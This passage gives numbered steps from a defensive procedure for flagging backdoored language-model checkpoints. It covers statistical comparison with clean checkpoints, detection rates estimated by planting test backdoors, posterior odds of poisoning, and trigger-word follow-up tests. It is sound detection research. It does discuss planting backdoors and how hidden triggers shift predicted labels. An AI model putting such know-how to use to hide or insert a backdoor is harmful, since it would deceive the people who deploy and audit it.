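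5. Keep unusual clean checkpoints in the set. Remove one only if there is evidence of a backdoor that does not depend on its score.
6. Calculate p and flag the suspect if it is no larger than the chosen rate. If there are too few clean checkpoints to reach that rate, report the rank and the size of the gap without a verdict.
7. Estimate the detection rate separately for each architecture by planting backdoors in some of the clean checkpoints. Use several attacks and training intensities, including weak backdoors, and apply the same threshold to all of them.
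8. Use the odds formula to estimate how likely a flagged model is to be poisoned, with a range of guesses for how common backdoors are. Use the upper limit on the false alarm rate as well as the best estimate.
9. Follow up each flag with a test that does not depend on the geometry of the vectors. For example, fine-tune the suspect on a simple task, insert the words the scanner found into new texts, and check whether they change the predicted labels far more often than ordinary words do. If the scanner found only a vector and no words, a search for words has to come first.
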